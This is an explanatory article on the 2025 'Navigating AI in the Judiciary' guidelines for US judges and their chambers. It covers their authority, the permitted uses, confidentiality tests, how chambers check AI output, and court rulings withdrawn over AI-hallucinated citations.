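# "Navigating AI in the Judiciary": the 2025 guidelines for judges and their chambers

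## What the Guidelines are, who wrote them and what authority they have

*Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, by Dixon, Goddard and colleagues (2025), is a seven-page set of guidelines on how judges in the United States may use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work. Five judges and one professor published it in February 2025 as a preprint for volume 26 of *The Sedona Conference Journal*, a law journal. Its short name, the Guidelines, comes from its subtitle, "Guidelines for U.S. Judicial Officers Regarding the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence". A judicial officer is a judge or other person with the power to decide cases.

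The Guidelines are for judges because a judge's mistake with AI has different consequences from a lawyer's. A judge can punish a lawyer who cites invented cases. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi punished four lawyers and cancelled a civil trial because both sides had cited cases that AI had made up, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). But when judges make the same mistake, "it becomes the law," Scott Schlegel, one of the six authors, told the ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association.

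Taken literally, that is a little too strong. A trial judge's ruling binds the parties but sets no binding precedent for other courts, and a higher court can reverse it. The same article mentions federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who withdrew faulty rulings after litigants pointed out the errors, and a Georgia appeals court that overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge had relied on fake case law. But someone had to notice the errors each time, and an order that nobody challenges stays in force even if it relies on invented authority.

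### Chambers, prompts and the record

Chambers are a judge's office and the people who work in it, such as law clerks (often recent law graduates), interns and assistants. The parties send in briefs (written arguments), motions (requests for a ruling) and exhibits. Clerks read these, look up the law and write memos or draft orders. The judge makes the decision, and edits and signs the orders. In *Balancing the Scales*, Regalia recommends AI to judges by describing this work at eight in the evening, when the clerks have gone home and the pile of briefs is still growing.

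Generative AI (GenAI) produces new text, images, sound or video in answer to a prompt, the request a user types in. The text tools run on large language models. Developers train these models on essentially all the text on the internet, trillions of words according to Wisconsin Lawyer, adjusting each model until it predicts well which fragment of a word comes next. When a user sends a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, which is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers.

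That loop does not guarantee that the result is true. Case citations have a regular form (two names, a volume number, an abbreviated series of law reports, a page, a year), and a model can produce a citation in that form for a decision that no court ever issued. The usual word for such plausible but false output is hallucination.

An accurate answer from a chatbot can also cause problems. A judge is supposed to decide on the record, meaning the evidence and arguments that both sides have seen and could answer. Suppose a judge in a case about a collapsed scaffold asks a chatbot how much weight such scaffolds normally bear. The reply may be correct, but no witness gave it, and neither side knows the judge has read it. Lawyers call this extrajudicial information, meaning information from outside the record that the parties have had no chance to contest. An ex parte communication is contact about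 a case between the judge and one side, or an outsider, without the other parties present or informed.

Whether an AI system's reply counts as such a communication is unsettled. In May 2024, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that supports state courts, published *AI and the Courts*, interim guidance from a team of court leaders. The team thought that AI output could "arguably" fall under the ban, and that relying on it could also break the rule against judges investigating cases independently. Dixon and colleagues do not settle the question, but they warn of the risk of relying on extrajudicial information and add that local rules may require a judge to disclose the use of AI.

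### The four parts of the text

Part I, on fundamental principles, bases the judge's sole responsibility for every decision on the rule that judicial authority belongs only to judicial officers, never to an AI system. It also warns about extrajudicial information, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it) and confirmation bias (the tendency to accept an answer because it fits what one already believes). Part II, on capabilities and limitations, covers what may happen to the information a user types into a tool, what material the developer trained the tool on, and why a human must check the output. Part III lists fourteen potential uses, from legal research to scheduling. Part IV, on implementation, is a single paragraph that calls for regular updates and notes that, as of February 2025, no known GenAI tool had fully solved the hallucination problem.

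The Guidelines don't list forbidden uses, and Part IV doesn't assign anyone to update the Guidelines. Five of the six authors, all except Dixon, did publish a longer guide in August 2026. eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge's Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (2026) summarizes it.

### The authors and the organizations around them

The judges came from several levels of the court system. In 2025, Herbert B. Dixon Jr. was a senior judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, a local trial court. Xavier Rodriguez was a federal district judge in the Western District of Texas, and Allison H. Goddard was a federal magistrate judge in the Southern District of California. Magistrate judges handle much of the work before a federal trial, including settlement conferences. Schlegel was a judge of the Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, a state court separate from the federal Fifth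 Circuit. Samuel A. Thumma was a judge of the Arizona Court of Appeals, Division One. None of these judges was on a state supreme court, which usually makes the rules for a state's judges.

The sixth author, Maura R. Grossman, was a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada and taught at Osgoode Hall Law School. Grossman also served American courts as a special master, someone a court appoints to handle part of a case.

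Several authors were keen users of AI, which probably helps explain why the text has a long list of uses but no list of bans. Goddard told the ABA Journal that other judges' standing orders on lawyers' use of AI "smell like fear" and could discourage people from trying the tools. Schlegel was using AI to search case records, and Thumma was using it to write articles.

The six worked together on a task force of the ABA, the national voluntary association of American lawyers. The ABA's president set up the Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence in August 2023, according to the president's letter in its first report, ABA (2024). The six belonged to its working group on AI and the courts. The task force lasted two years. It issued its final report in December 2025, and the ABA Center for Innovation took over its work, LawNext (2025) reported.

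The Guidelines came from the ABA's group, but The Sedona Conference published them in its journal. The Sedona Conference is a nonprofit research and educational institute in Phoenix, Arizona, founded in 1997 by the attorney Richard Braman. It brings judges, lawyers and experts together to discuss unsettled questions of law, and Braman created the journal to publish the best papers from these meetings. The institute is better known for its working groups' commentaries, which go through roughly six to twelve months of public comment and peer review, according to The Sedona Conference's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Publication in the journal does not mean the Guidelines went through that process. The Guidelines can also be confused with the work of The Sedona Conference's AI working group, which was launched in January 2025, a month before the Guidelines appeared. CRA's *The Sedona Conference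 Working Group 13 on Artificial Intelligence and the Law* announces that group's first meeting.

Several versions of the preprint are in circulation, with slight differences. Dixon and colleagues' text of 18 February 2025 ends by calling human verification essential "for all use cases", which became "all judicial use cases" in the text of 24 February. The later version also drops "necessarily" from the statement that GenAI responses "may not necessarily be" the most correct ones. EDRM, an organization for electronic discovery professionals, republished the piece and corrected the name of Thumma's court, which the preprints give as "District One". It is hard to establish whether the finished journal volume contains further changes. The Sedona Conference has two catalogue records for the piece under volume 26, and one of them points to another preprint file.

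### What binds a judge and what does not

The first page of the Guidelines states that they give the consensus view of "these Working Group members only", and expressly not the views of the ABA, its task force or The Sedona Conference. Some headlines credited these organizations anyway. One news item, *ABA Issues AI Guidelines for Judiciary, Emphasizing Human Oversight* (2025), credited the ABA, while the law firm Reed Smith credited The Sedona Conference. According to LawNext, the task force's final report also presents the Guidelines as the task force's own work. eDiscovery Today's *Year 2 Report on the Impact* (2025) describes the same report but identifies the six authors as members of the working group.

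Being described in a task force report does not make the Guidelines ABA policy, because the ABA takes positions through votes of its House of Delegates. It did so in a 2019 resolution on AI, which the State Bar of Michigan's *JI-155* (2023) cites, but that resolution only urged courts to address the issues. The Guidelines bind no court and carry no penalty, and official adoption would have given them more prestige but no more legal force, because the ABA has no power over judges.

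The enforceable duties come from codes of judicial conduct. The ABA publishes a Model Code, which has no force until a state adopts it in some form. According to Judicial Conduct Reporter (2024), "shall" marks a mandatory rule in the Model Code and most state codes and "should" leaves a matter to the judge's discretion, whereas the code for federal judges uses "should" almost throughout. State disciplinary bodies can admonish, reprimand or suspend a judge, and in some cases remove one from office.

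A judicial code can cover AI without mentioning it. The NCSC guidance goes through the Model Code rule by rule and identifies several that apply, including the duties to be competent, act impartially and supervise staff. Arizona has gone further and added technological competence to its judicial code, apparently the first state to do so, according to Esquire Solutions' *AI Drives Arizona’s First-in-Nation Judicial Tech Competence Rule*.

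Local rules and court policies apply in addition to the codes. In September 2025, for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ordered an interim policy on GenAI for judicial officers and court staff. In that state, the protection a judge gets from following advice can also depend on its source. According to Pennsylvania JEAB's *General Ethics Guidance No. 2-2025* (2025), a judge who obtains an advisory opinion from the state's judicial ethics board and complies with it can expect this to carry "substantial weight" in any disciplinary case. The board's general guidance gives less protection. The Guidelines guarantee none, though a judge could still cite them as evidence of care.

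Dixon and colleagues write that a judge "must" remain impartial, an obligation that comes from the conduct codes. Their statement that GenAI tools "may" help to draft routine orders is an opinion about good practice, and a judge whose own court forbids such tools cannot rely on that opinion to justify using them.

### Guidance for judges before February 2025

West Virginia (13 October 2023) and Michigan (27 October 2023) issued ethics opinions on judges' use of AI sixteen months before the Guidelines came out. Gray (2024), writing for the NCSC, identifies them as the first advisory opinions on the subject. Schlegel told the ABA Journal that lawyers had plenty of guidelines "but there was nothing that existed for judges," which was no longer true when the Guidelines came out.

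West Virginia's opinion allows AI for research, calls its use in drafting an opinion or order "a gray area", and says that a judge should "NEVER" use it to reach the outcome of a case. It compares AI to a law clerk, whose work the judge must check and whom the judge cannot blame for mistakes. It is stricter than the Guidelines in one respect, because it requires the judge to decide how to rule and then give the program that decision, so that the draft follows it. The Guidelines don't include this step.

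Michigan's opinion deals mainly with competence. But the State Bar of Michigan also distinguishes between using AI to decide and using it to inform a decision, and advises courts to put their analysis on the record.

England and Wales followed on 12 December 2023 with the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023). Haynes Boone's *The UK Courts and Tribunals Judiciary Issues Guidance to Judicial Office Holders* (2024) notes that it too was non-binding, but it had the support of the Lady Chief Justice and other senior judges, which the American Guidelines lacked. Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful “secondary tool”, judges told* gives its main points. Judges could use AI to summarize long texts, prepare presentations and write emails, and should discuss with their staff how the staff used it. The guidance called AI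 tools "a poor way of conducting research" to find new information that a judge cannot verify. The Guidelines are more permissive, accepting legal research with a tool trained on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal sources. The English judiciary replaced its document in April 2025 and again that October, with a new edition of the *Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025).

The NCSC then issued interim guidance in May 2024, and a Michigan Judicial Council workgroup followed in October with a 44-page report, *Generative AI and the Courts Workgroup Report and Recommendations* (2024).

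Schlegel's remark is easier to defend as a description of August 2023, when the ABA set up its task force, two months before West Virginia's opinion. Even in early 2025, American judges seem to have lacked something narrower, a short text by fellow judges for both state and federal courts that went through the work of chambers task by task and named where AI could help.

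## Choosing the task and the tool, and protecting confidential information

The fourteen potential uses in Part III of the Guidelines cover roughly seven kinds of work.

| Work | Uses in Part III | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Legal research | The tool "was trained on" a comprehensive collection of reputable authorities, and the user remembers that it can make errors |
| The case file | Searching and summarizing depositions (sworn testimony taken before trial), exhibits and written arguments; timelines of events; organizing documents | None |
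| The parties' filings | Finding misstatements of the law and missing authorities | The tool only assists |
| Writing | Administrative orders; notices and other communications; editing and proofreading draft opinions | Orders must be "routine" and notices "standard" |
| Speech and languages | Real-time transcripts; translation of foreign documents | Unofficial or preliminary versions only |
| Running the court | Scheduling; time and workload studies; analysis of court data and workflows | None |
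| The public | Accessibility services, including help for people without a lawyer | None |

All fourteen tasks are also subject to the general duties in Parts I and II, but only legal research has an express condition of its own. The others are limited by an adjective, such as "routine", which the guidelines don't define. An order that moves a hearing by a week is surely routine, but one that excludes a key witness is not, even if it is just as short.

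The main task missing from the Guidelines is drafting an opinion on the merits, the decision about which side is right. AI may proofread a draft opinion, but that assumes someone has already written one. Weighing evidence and judging whether a witness is truthful are also missing. However, the Guidelines describe themselves as not exhaustive, so leaving out a task does not prohibit using AI for it.

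Canadian courts have since set stricter limits. Quebec's courts jointly adopted guidelines that bar judges from using generative AI to do legal reasoning, assess credibility or draft reasons, according to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026). In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published guidelines with examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026).

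### Training and retrieval

The condition on legal research is imprecise because most legal research tools don't get their answers from training alone. Training doesn't store court decisions in a form the model can look up, and it doesn't include rulings issued after it ends.

Legal tools mostly add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a set of documents for the passages most relevant to the user's question. It then sends the question and those passages to a language model, which writes an answer from the passages. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025), who co-wrote the Guidelines, borrows the term "open-book" for such an answer. According to Canada's Office of the Commissioner for Federal Judicial Affairs, Lexis+ AI, for example, generates responses from its publisher's own repository of legal content.

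The language model inside such a tool can be a general one. Taken literally, the condition could therefore exclude a tool that searches a complete and current law library, because its model was not trained on that library. It could also allow an ordinary chatbot, since the text of the internet includes many court decisions. Dixon and colleagues presumably meant a tool that draws its answers from reputable authorities. It is easy to confuse training a model on legal texts with giving it access to them. Rodriguez explains in one place that a tool could not do legal analysis because it had no connection to a legal database, and in a footnote that it was "not trained on U.S. legal authorities". The first explanation is better, because the tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model whose training text almost certainly included American law.

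Retrieval makes the model less likely to invent a case, because it has real passages to work from. The publisher can add new rulings without retraining the model, and the judge can click through to the source. But the search can miss the decision that controls the case, and the model can misdescribe a real decision. Legal research tools also have trouble with the hierarchy of authority (which court's ruling prevails over another's), according to a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that Rodriguez cites.

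Smaller errors may be harder to catch. *Canadian Courts and Generative AI*, a column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, gives the example of a tool that replaces "reasonable" with "fair". The change hardly matters in ordinary prose, but in a negligence case, a court that asks what a "fair person" would have done may reach a different result.

The collection can also bias an answer. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, points out that a question about employment discrimination may retrieve more articles from the defense side, because large firms publish more. Butler (2026) reports in *Reimagining justice* that Braswell therefore asks the tool for contrary views. Braswell also built a small reference tool by uploading the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the district's local rules and standing orders. The tool is instructed to answer only from a rule,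 cite the rule every time and state when it has no answer. It requires no training on the rules and is probably safer than a general chatbot for procedural questions.

### The test for confidential material

Unless a court runs the model on its own machines, a prompt goes to a company's servers. Dixon and colleagues warn that the developer may sell or disclose what users type, and may use it to train its model further. They say users should not put confidential, privileged, health or personally identifiable information in prompts unless they are "reasonably confident" that the tool will keep it confidential.

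"Reasonably" requires more than a hunch, but the Guidelines give little detail about what would be enough. They tell users always to review the terms of service for confidentiality, privacy and security, but don't specify which terms are acceptable. Rodriguez is more specific, saying that the provider should not train its model on nonpublic data and should have adequate cybersecurity. Many commercial providers promise in their contracts not to train on prompts. In Rodriguez's experiment, the court's IT department vetted the vendor, which few judges could do themselves, before chambers uploaded anything.

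Many tools keep a record of past sessions, called prompt history. The Guidelines ask users to consider whether there is good reason to keep it, or to disable or delete it, and leave the choice open. Deleting it leaves less for an intruder to find, but keeping it could let chambers show what they had asked if a party later complained that a chatbot had influenced the ruling.

The test matters even for proofreading, which seems the most harmless task on the list, because an unreleased opinion reveals who will win and is among the most sensitive documents in chambers. Lee writes that under Quebec's guidelines, judges should not put draft judgments or notes on pending cases into commercial tools. The American guidelines cover these documents only under the general word "confidential."

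England and Wales have a stricter rule for public chatbots. The October 2025 guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary was still the latest edition when the judiciary issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in October 2026. The guidance forbids judges to enter anything that is not already in the public domain, however confident they are. Judges should treat whatever they type as "published to all the world", even if they have been able to switch off the chat history, which they should do where possible. Unlike the Guidelines, the guidance also requires a judge who reveals private information by mistake to contact a leadership judge and the Judicial Office.

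A flat ban is easier to follow than a test of confidence, especially for a clerk in a hurry. It helps less with paid tools that promise confidentiality. The English guidance tells judges to make sure such tools are secure, so they have to make much the same judgment as American judges.

### Bail and sentencing tools

Part II separately cautions judges about tools that help them decide on release before trial, the consequences of a conviction or "other significant events". Users should exercise "great caution" with these tools, and how the developer trained them and tested them for validity, reliability and bias is "critically important". Part III includes none of these uses, but Part II assumes that some judges have such tools and doesn't tell them to stop using them.

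Many of these tools are statistical formulas, not chatbots. Developers use the records of past defendants to find which facts (age, earlier arrests, missed court dates) were associated with a new arrest or a failure to appear, and give each fact a weight. The tool then adds up the weights that apply to a new defendant to produce a score. It is valid if people with high scores fail to appear or reoffend more often than people with low scores, and reliable if the same facts produce the same score, whoever enters them.

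Bias is harder to assess, because a tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants. In each group, police later rearrest 60% of the people with a high score and 20% of those with a low score, so a score means the same thing in both. But 750 people in the first group have a high score, against 250 in the second. Of the 500 people in the first group whom police never rearrest, 300 had a high score, or 60%. In the second group, 100 out of 700 did, or about 14%. Dixon and colleagues don't say which measure a judge should ask about. The news organization ProPublica had already exposed discriminatory results from COMPAS, a tool American criminal courts used to predict reoffending, as the Slaw column notes.

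Human review doesn't help much with a risk score. A judge can check a citation against the published decision, but can't check a risk score until the defendant has been released and has either returned to court or not. Evidence that the scores are accurate therefore has to come from tests of the tool on earlier defendants, preferably from the same area.

### How judges use the tools

The most detailed account of these choices in a real case comes from Rodriguez's experiment. Rodriguez tried *La Union Del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a challenge to a 2021 Texas election law, without a jury. The trial involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. The court's filing system allowed only keyword searches, and many documents in it had no searchable text. Merlin, which sells document-search software, set up a secure site for the case, and chambers uploaded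 about a thousand documents to it.

Rodriguez then compared summaries by clerks and interns with Merlin's. A common estimate is that an experienced lawyer or paralegal summarizes 25 pages of testimony in an hour, and the clerks and interns took much longer. Merlin described the curbside voting process (voting from a car outside the polling place) within seconds, drawing on several witnesses. The comparison was uneven because the intern had to work from one witness's testimony on one day. Rodriguez judged the intern's version more focused and better suited to an opinion, and used Merlin's as a starting point for finding evidence through its links.

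Rodriguez also tested drafting, but only after publishing the ruling. Rodriguez first asked for findings and legal conclusions on one free-speech claim. Only two or three of the resulting 12 pages were relevant, and some of the rest concerned parties no longer in the case. In a second, much longer prompt, Rodriguez asked for facts only, named the parties and the issues, and called the results "impressive". The prompt, though, included a request for conclusions "showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech. Rodriguez acknowledges having to build judgments about the case into the prompt. This did no harm after the ruling, but the same prompt used before a ruling would have led the tool to collect evidence for one side.

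By April 2026 Rodriguez was describing a wider use. In a passage from The Washington Post that Althouse (2026) quotes, the judge describes beginning the review of a hypothetical age discrimination case by uploading everything and then asking for statements "that appear discriminatory". Part III allows searching the file, but this search comes close to the question the court has to answer.

Interviews with thirteen other judges suggest more modest habits. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* describes hour-long interviews that the center and the Thomson Reuters Institute jointly conducted in October and November 2025 with state and federal judges from ten states. All thirteen used the technology, as expected, because the researchers had picked early adopters. A random survey gives a better idea of average use, at least among federal judges. Practice Source's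 *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* reports that more than 60% had used generative AI in their work but fewer than one in four did so daily or weekly.

Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that the thirteen judges mostly used AI for low-risk tasks such as planning educational events, finding ideas for speeches and writing up meeting notes. Part III doesn't mention speeches or educational events. Some judges also used AI to summarize long filings or brainstorm questions for oral argument, and some had tried using it to draft opinions after deciding the case themselves. Several avoided using it for legal research, the first use listed in Part III, because checking the answers took as much time as the tool saved. Several compared the tool to a judicial intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already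 knew. That is a sensible protection against error, but it also keeps judges from using the tool where they most need help.

To protect confidential information, some of them didn't upload nonpublic documents to free tools, while others relied on private or incognito modes. Such a mode may limit what the provider keeps, but the provider still receives the text, so the mode is weak support for "reasonable confidence". In IAPP's *US federal judges discuss the intersection of emerging technology, AI*, James Boasberg, a federal judge who did not use AI for judicial work, named privacy and sealed cases among the problems still to solve.

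### The dispute over summaries

The Guidelines and the English guidance both treat summarizing as ordinary support work. Amy Salyzyn, a Canadian law professor, is the best-known critic of that view. Slaw (2025) credits her with identifying the "corrosive risks" of AI in courts, meaning small errors and biases that build up. The Slaw column on those risks argues that summarizing facts involves choosing words, and that models have their own patterns of word choice. It cites research in which ChatGPT wrote reference letters that called men "respectful" and women "stunning". It also argues that human oversight may not be enough, because a judge looking for invented facts may not notice a slanted adjective.

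A second column, Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, adds that a judge who starts from a machine's summary gradually becomes the editor of a judgment rather than its author. It cites a study of more than 140,000 legal memos written by ChatGPT. The memos tended to recommend prosecution even on minimal evidence, but the study is weaker evidence about summaries because the memos gave recommendations. Salyzyn's latest column, *Summarize This?* (2026), came out on 27 October and discusses one feature of the new guidelines that the Canadian Judicial Council had released a week earlier.

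The usual reply is that the summary only helps the judge get started. Cain, Spence and colleagues say the same about arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties hire in place of a court, because parties have a right to a decision on their actual submissions. The English guidance likewise tells judges always to read the underlying documents. Clerks' summaries also leave things out, and Rodriguez adds that a careless judge can copy from the winning side's brief without any AI.

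This reply holds if the judge reads the documents, although doing so uses up much of the time saved. Links to the source can't fully replace that reading, because they help a judge check what a summary says without showing what it omits. In the two summaries of curbside voting, for example, the intern recorded testimony that the process may take upwards of 45 minutes. Merlin had the same transcript, but its longer answer covered staff training and security and left out the time. A judge could have confirmed every sentence of that answer without learning about the wait, which could matter in a case about burdens on voters.

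### Sorting three jobs

Suppose that in one morning a judge has to summarize a public brief, review a sealed medical exhibit, and hold a bail hearing for which the file contains a risk score.

Summarizing the brief is one of the listed tasks, though the judge still has to read the brief before ruling on it. The tool needs no legal database, because it works from the brief itself. If the judge then asks whether the brief states the law correctly, that is a different task, and the tool needs access to current legal authorities. The data are public, so even the English rule would permit using a public chatbot. Read literally, the American rule is slightly stricter, because it covers personally identifiable information, including the many names in a brief.

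The medical exhibit involves the same task, and Part III specifically mentions exhibits, but this one is sealed, so no one should put it into a public chatbot. A secure tool may be acceptable if its terms prohibit training on uploads, the court's IT staff have approved it and someone has decided what happens to the prompt history. The judge should also check whether the sealing order allows an outside company to hold the document. If any of this is uncertain, a person should read the exhibit without AI.

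The main problem with the risk score is the tool. The judge needs to know what the score predicts, who tested it and on which defendants, and how often it was wrong for different groups. If nobody in the courtroom knows this, the score deserves little or no weight. A general chatbot's estimate would be worse, because it could change from one attempt to the next and the judge would have no test results for that use.

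## Checking the output and keeping the decision with the judge

Dixon and colleagues state the duty to check AI output three times in seven pages. Under Part I, judges answer for any order or opinion issued in their name, so chambers must verify the finished work whenever they have used AI. Part II requires a human to check each response from a tool. Part IV extends the duty to all outputs and all judicial uses, which would include a hearing schedule as well as a constitutional ruling. None of the three passages gives a method, so a clerk still has to work out what to compare a draft with and how much of it to check.

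### Checking citations

The clerk needs to check that each cited case exists, that any quotation matches the original word for word, and that the case supports the point. Confirming that a case exists takes seconds in a legal database. Checking that it supports the point takes longest, because an accurately quoted sentence may come from a dissent or from the court's account of the losing argument. The clerk also needs to confirm that no later ruling has overturned the case.

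Even a low error rate adds up over a whole order. Suppose a draft has 20 citations, and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance of at least one error.

Spot checks don't help much. If exactly one of the 20 citations is wrong, a clerk who checks five at random has a one-in-four chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, the clerk would have to check 18, and checking all 20 would take little more work.

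The 2% is only an assumption. The best-known measurements of legal research tools, by Varun Magesh and colleagues, date from 2024 and are a poor guide to the tools on sale in late 2026. Chambers could get a more useful figure by counting errors themselves. If clerks check 300 citations from one tool and find no errors, its true error rate is probably below 1%. (With no errors in n independent checks, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.) They would have to restart the count whenever the vendor changed the model.

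### Schlegel's ten phases

Schlegel (2025), one of the guidelines' six authors, sets out a fuller method in *AI in Chambers*. It divides the work on an appeal into ten phases, and Schlegel describes it as one judge's evolving approach, not official policy.

Phase 1 involves no AI. The judge reads the briefs and the record, identifies the trial court errors that the losing side alleges, does some legal research, chooses a direction for the analysis and considers whether the case is suitable for AI. In Phase 2 chambers prompt the tool to write a neutral bench memo, a summary that prepares the judge for the case, and to draw no conclusions. In Phase 3 they test how well the tool understands the dispute by asking for the strongest argument for the trial court's ruling, then the best counterargument, and the facts that one side stresses and the other ignores. In Phase 4 they write down the tool's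 mistakes, including any factual claims that the record doesn't support.

Drafting starts in Phase 5, "once a position is set". The sample prompt states the outcome and leaves a blank for the reasons. The AI tool adjusts the style to match the judge's earlier rulings in Phase 6, then looks for doubtful citations and overstatements in Phase 7. In Phase 8, chambers run the draft through a citation checker such as those from Westlaw or Lexis. A person then confirms that the record supports every factual statement, that the draft deals with every alleged error, and that no citation is inaccurate, misquoted or overruled. Chambers review recurring errors and time saved each month in Phase 9, and maintain a library of good prompts in Phase 10.

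The judge therefore decides before the tool drafts, but the tool may already have influenced the decision. Phase 1 produces only a direction. The judge doesn't have to settle on a position until Phase 5, and by then has read an AI memo and the arguments the AI chose as the best. A judge who wanted to keep the decision separate from the AI's influence could write down the result and the main reasons at the end of Phase 1, and note any later change of mind.

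In Phase 7, a model without access to the original sources can't confirm that a quotation is exact, though it may well output a confirmation anyway. This phase is therefore safer for finding suspicious passages than for clearing the rest. According to the ABA Journal, Goddard and her clerks use AI this way to look for hallucinated cases before an order goes out.

Schlegel's framework goes further than the Guidelines he co-wrote, which mention drafting only for routine orders and standard notices. But he intends it mainly for narrower rulings made before a final judgment, and he warns against relying on AI to resolve ambiguous legal standards or interpret controlling precedent.

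### How bias weakens the check

The value of a human check depends on how carefully it is done. If a clerk checks all 20 citations in the earlier example and catches 90% of the wrong ones, the chance that the order still contains an error falls from 33% to about 4%. If the clerk has come to trust the tool and catches only half, the chance is about 18%. Chambers could truthfully state in both cases that a human had verified the order.

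That loss of attention is called automation bias. A good tool may make it worse, because a clerk who has found no errors for weeks has little reason to expect one today. "Navigating AI in the Judiciary" equates automation bias with becoming "anchored" to an answer, but it is useful to distinguish them. Anchoring means that a first answer pulls later judgments towards it, which can happen even to someone who checks everything. If an AI memo presents a dispute as being about a missed deadline, the judge may confirm every date and never consider whether the contract was valid.

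Confirmation bias affects which errors a judge catches. A judge who already favors the tenant is likely to check a quotation less carefully when it helps the tenant. In one prompt, Schlegel therefore asks the tool to be especially cautious about authority that seems "too on-point".

These biases make it hard to choose the best order of work. Deciding first protects the judge against anchoring, but it also gives the judge a result to confirm. The request for a counterargument in Phase 3 would probably help more if chambers repeated it once they had a draft.

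### Facts from outside the record

Facts need a different check from citations, because a statement can be true and still improper to rely on. Suppose the judge in the scaffold case asks a tool to summarize an engineer's report, and the summary includes the normal load for such scaffolds. If that figure came from the model's training rather than the report, it is extrajudicial information, even if a handbook confirms it. The clerk has to look for the figure in the record, as Schlegel's Phase 8 requires.

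If the figure seems important, the judge can raise it with both sides. Similarly, in technical cases, Goddard asks AI what questions a judge should put to the parties based on their briefs, and the parties then provide the answers. The tool still affects what the judge asks about, and Dixon and colleagues warn about outside "influences" as well as outside information.

The Guidelines defer to local rules on disclosing AI use and give no advice where there are none. The interim federal guidance of July 2025 at least recommends considering whether to disclose it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

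The parties can't easily tell whether a judge used AI. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reviews research finding that software for detecting AI-written text can fail on paraphrased or translated text, and can wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others. On the other hand, judges don't normally announce which clerk drafted an order, and a notice about AI could make a losing party distrust a sound ruling. The case for disclosure is strongest when the tool has supplied a fact or argument that neither side raised, because the parties would want to answer it.

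### The Neals and Wingate rulings

Two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025, five months after the Guidelines appeared. One of them, Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit in June. According to MeriTalk, the opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included quotations that the defendants said they had never made. Lawyers pointed out the mistakes (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026).

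The explanation came in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges. FedScoop reported that Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research "without authorization, without disclosure" and against the policies of his chambers and the school. The draft had also gone out before the usual review. The Star's *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US* (2025) reports that Neals called this "human error".

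On 20 July 2025, Mississippi judge Henry T. Wingate issued an order with wider effects, temporarily blocking a state law that restricted diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases it doesn't contain, and cited declarations from four people who did not appear in the record. The order also stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled programs because of the law.

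In a letter of 21 October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information on the docket, the court's official list of filings. An early draft then went on the docket before the normal review, which includes citation checking. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight".

The court also handled the correction badly. After the state reported the errors on 22 July, the court removed the order from public view, replaced it with a version backdated to 20 July, and refused to restore the original, calling the mistakes "clerical". Wingate explained in his letter that the word meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning. That is hard to accept, because the order misquoted the law it blocked.

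Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the corrected version still cited a case that doesn't exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation that same month. The citation had remained even though everyone in chambers knew, when the correction was made, that the first version was full of errors.

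On 22 October 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out the longer-lasting injunction Wingate had later issued, and ordered the district to give the case to another judge. The appeals court cited "extraordinarily grave errors" but imposed no sanction, and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The invented material was clearly one reason for the ruling, but the majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. At the hearing, one judge had asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

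The Guidelines have a line that bears on each failure, but leave practical questions open.

| Failure | Closest line in the Guidelines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invented parties, declarations and quotations | A human must verify every response | Who checks, and against which source |
| Drafts released before review | Judges are responsible for everything "produced in their name" | Final approval before an order goes on the docket |
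| An intern's secret use of ChatGPT | Judges "and those with whom they work" must protect the judiciary's integrity | Training and supervising interns; telling the judge about AI use |
| A fake case in the corrected order | A human must verify every response | How to correct an order, and whether the original stays public |
| Parties not told about the AI | Local rules may require disclosure | What to do where there is no rule |

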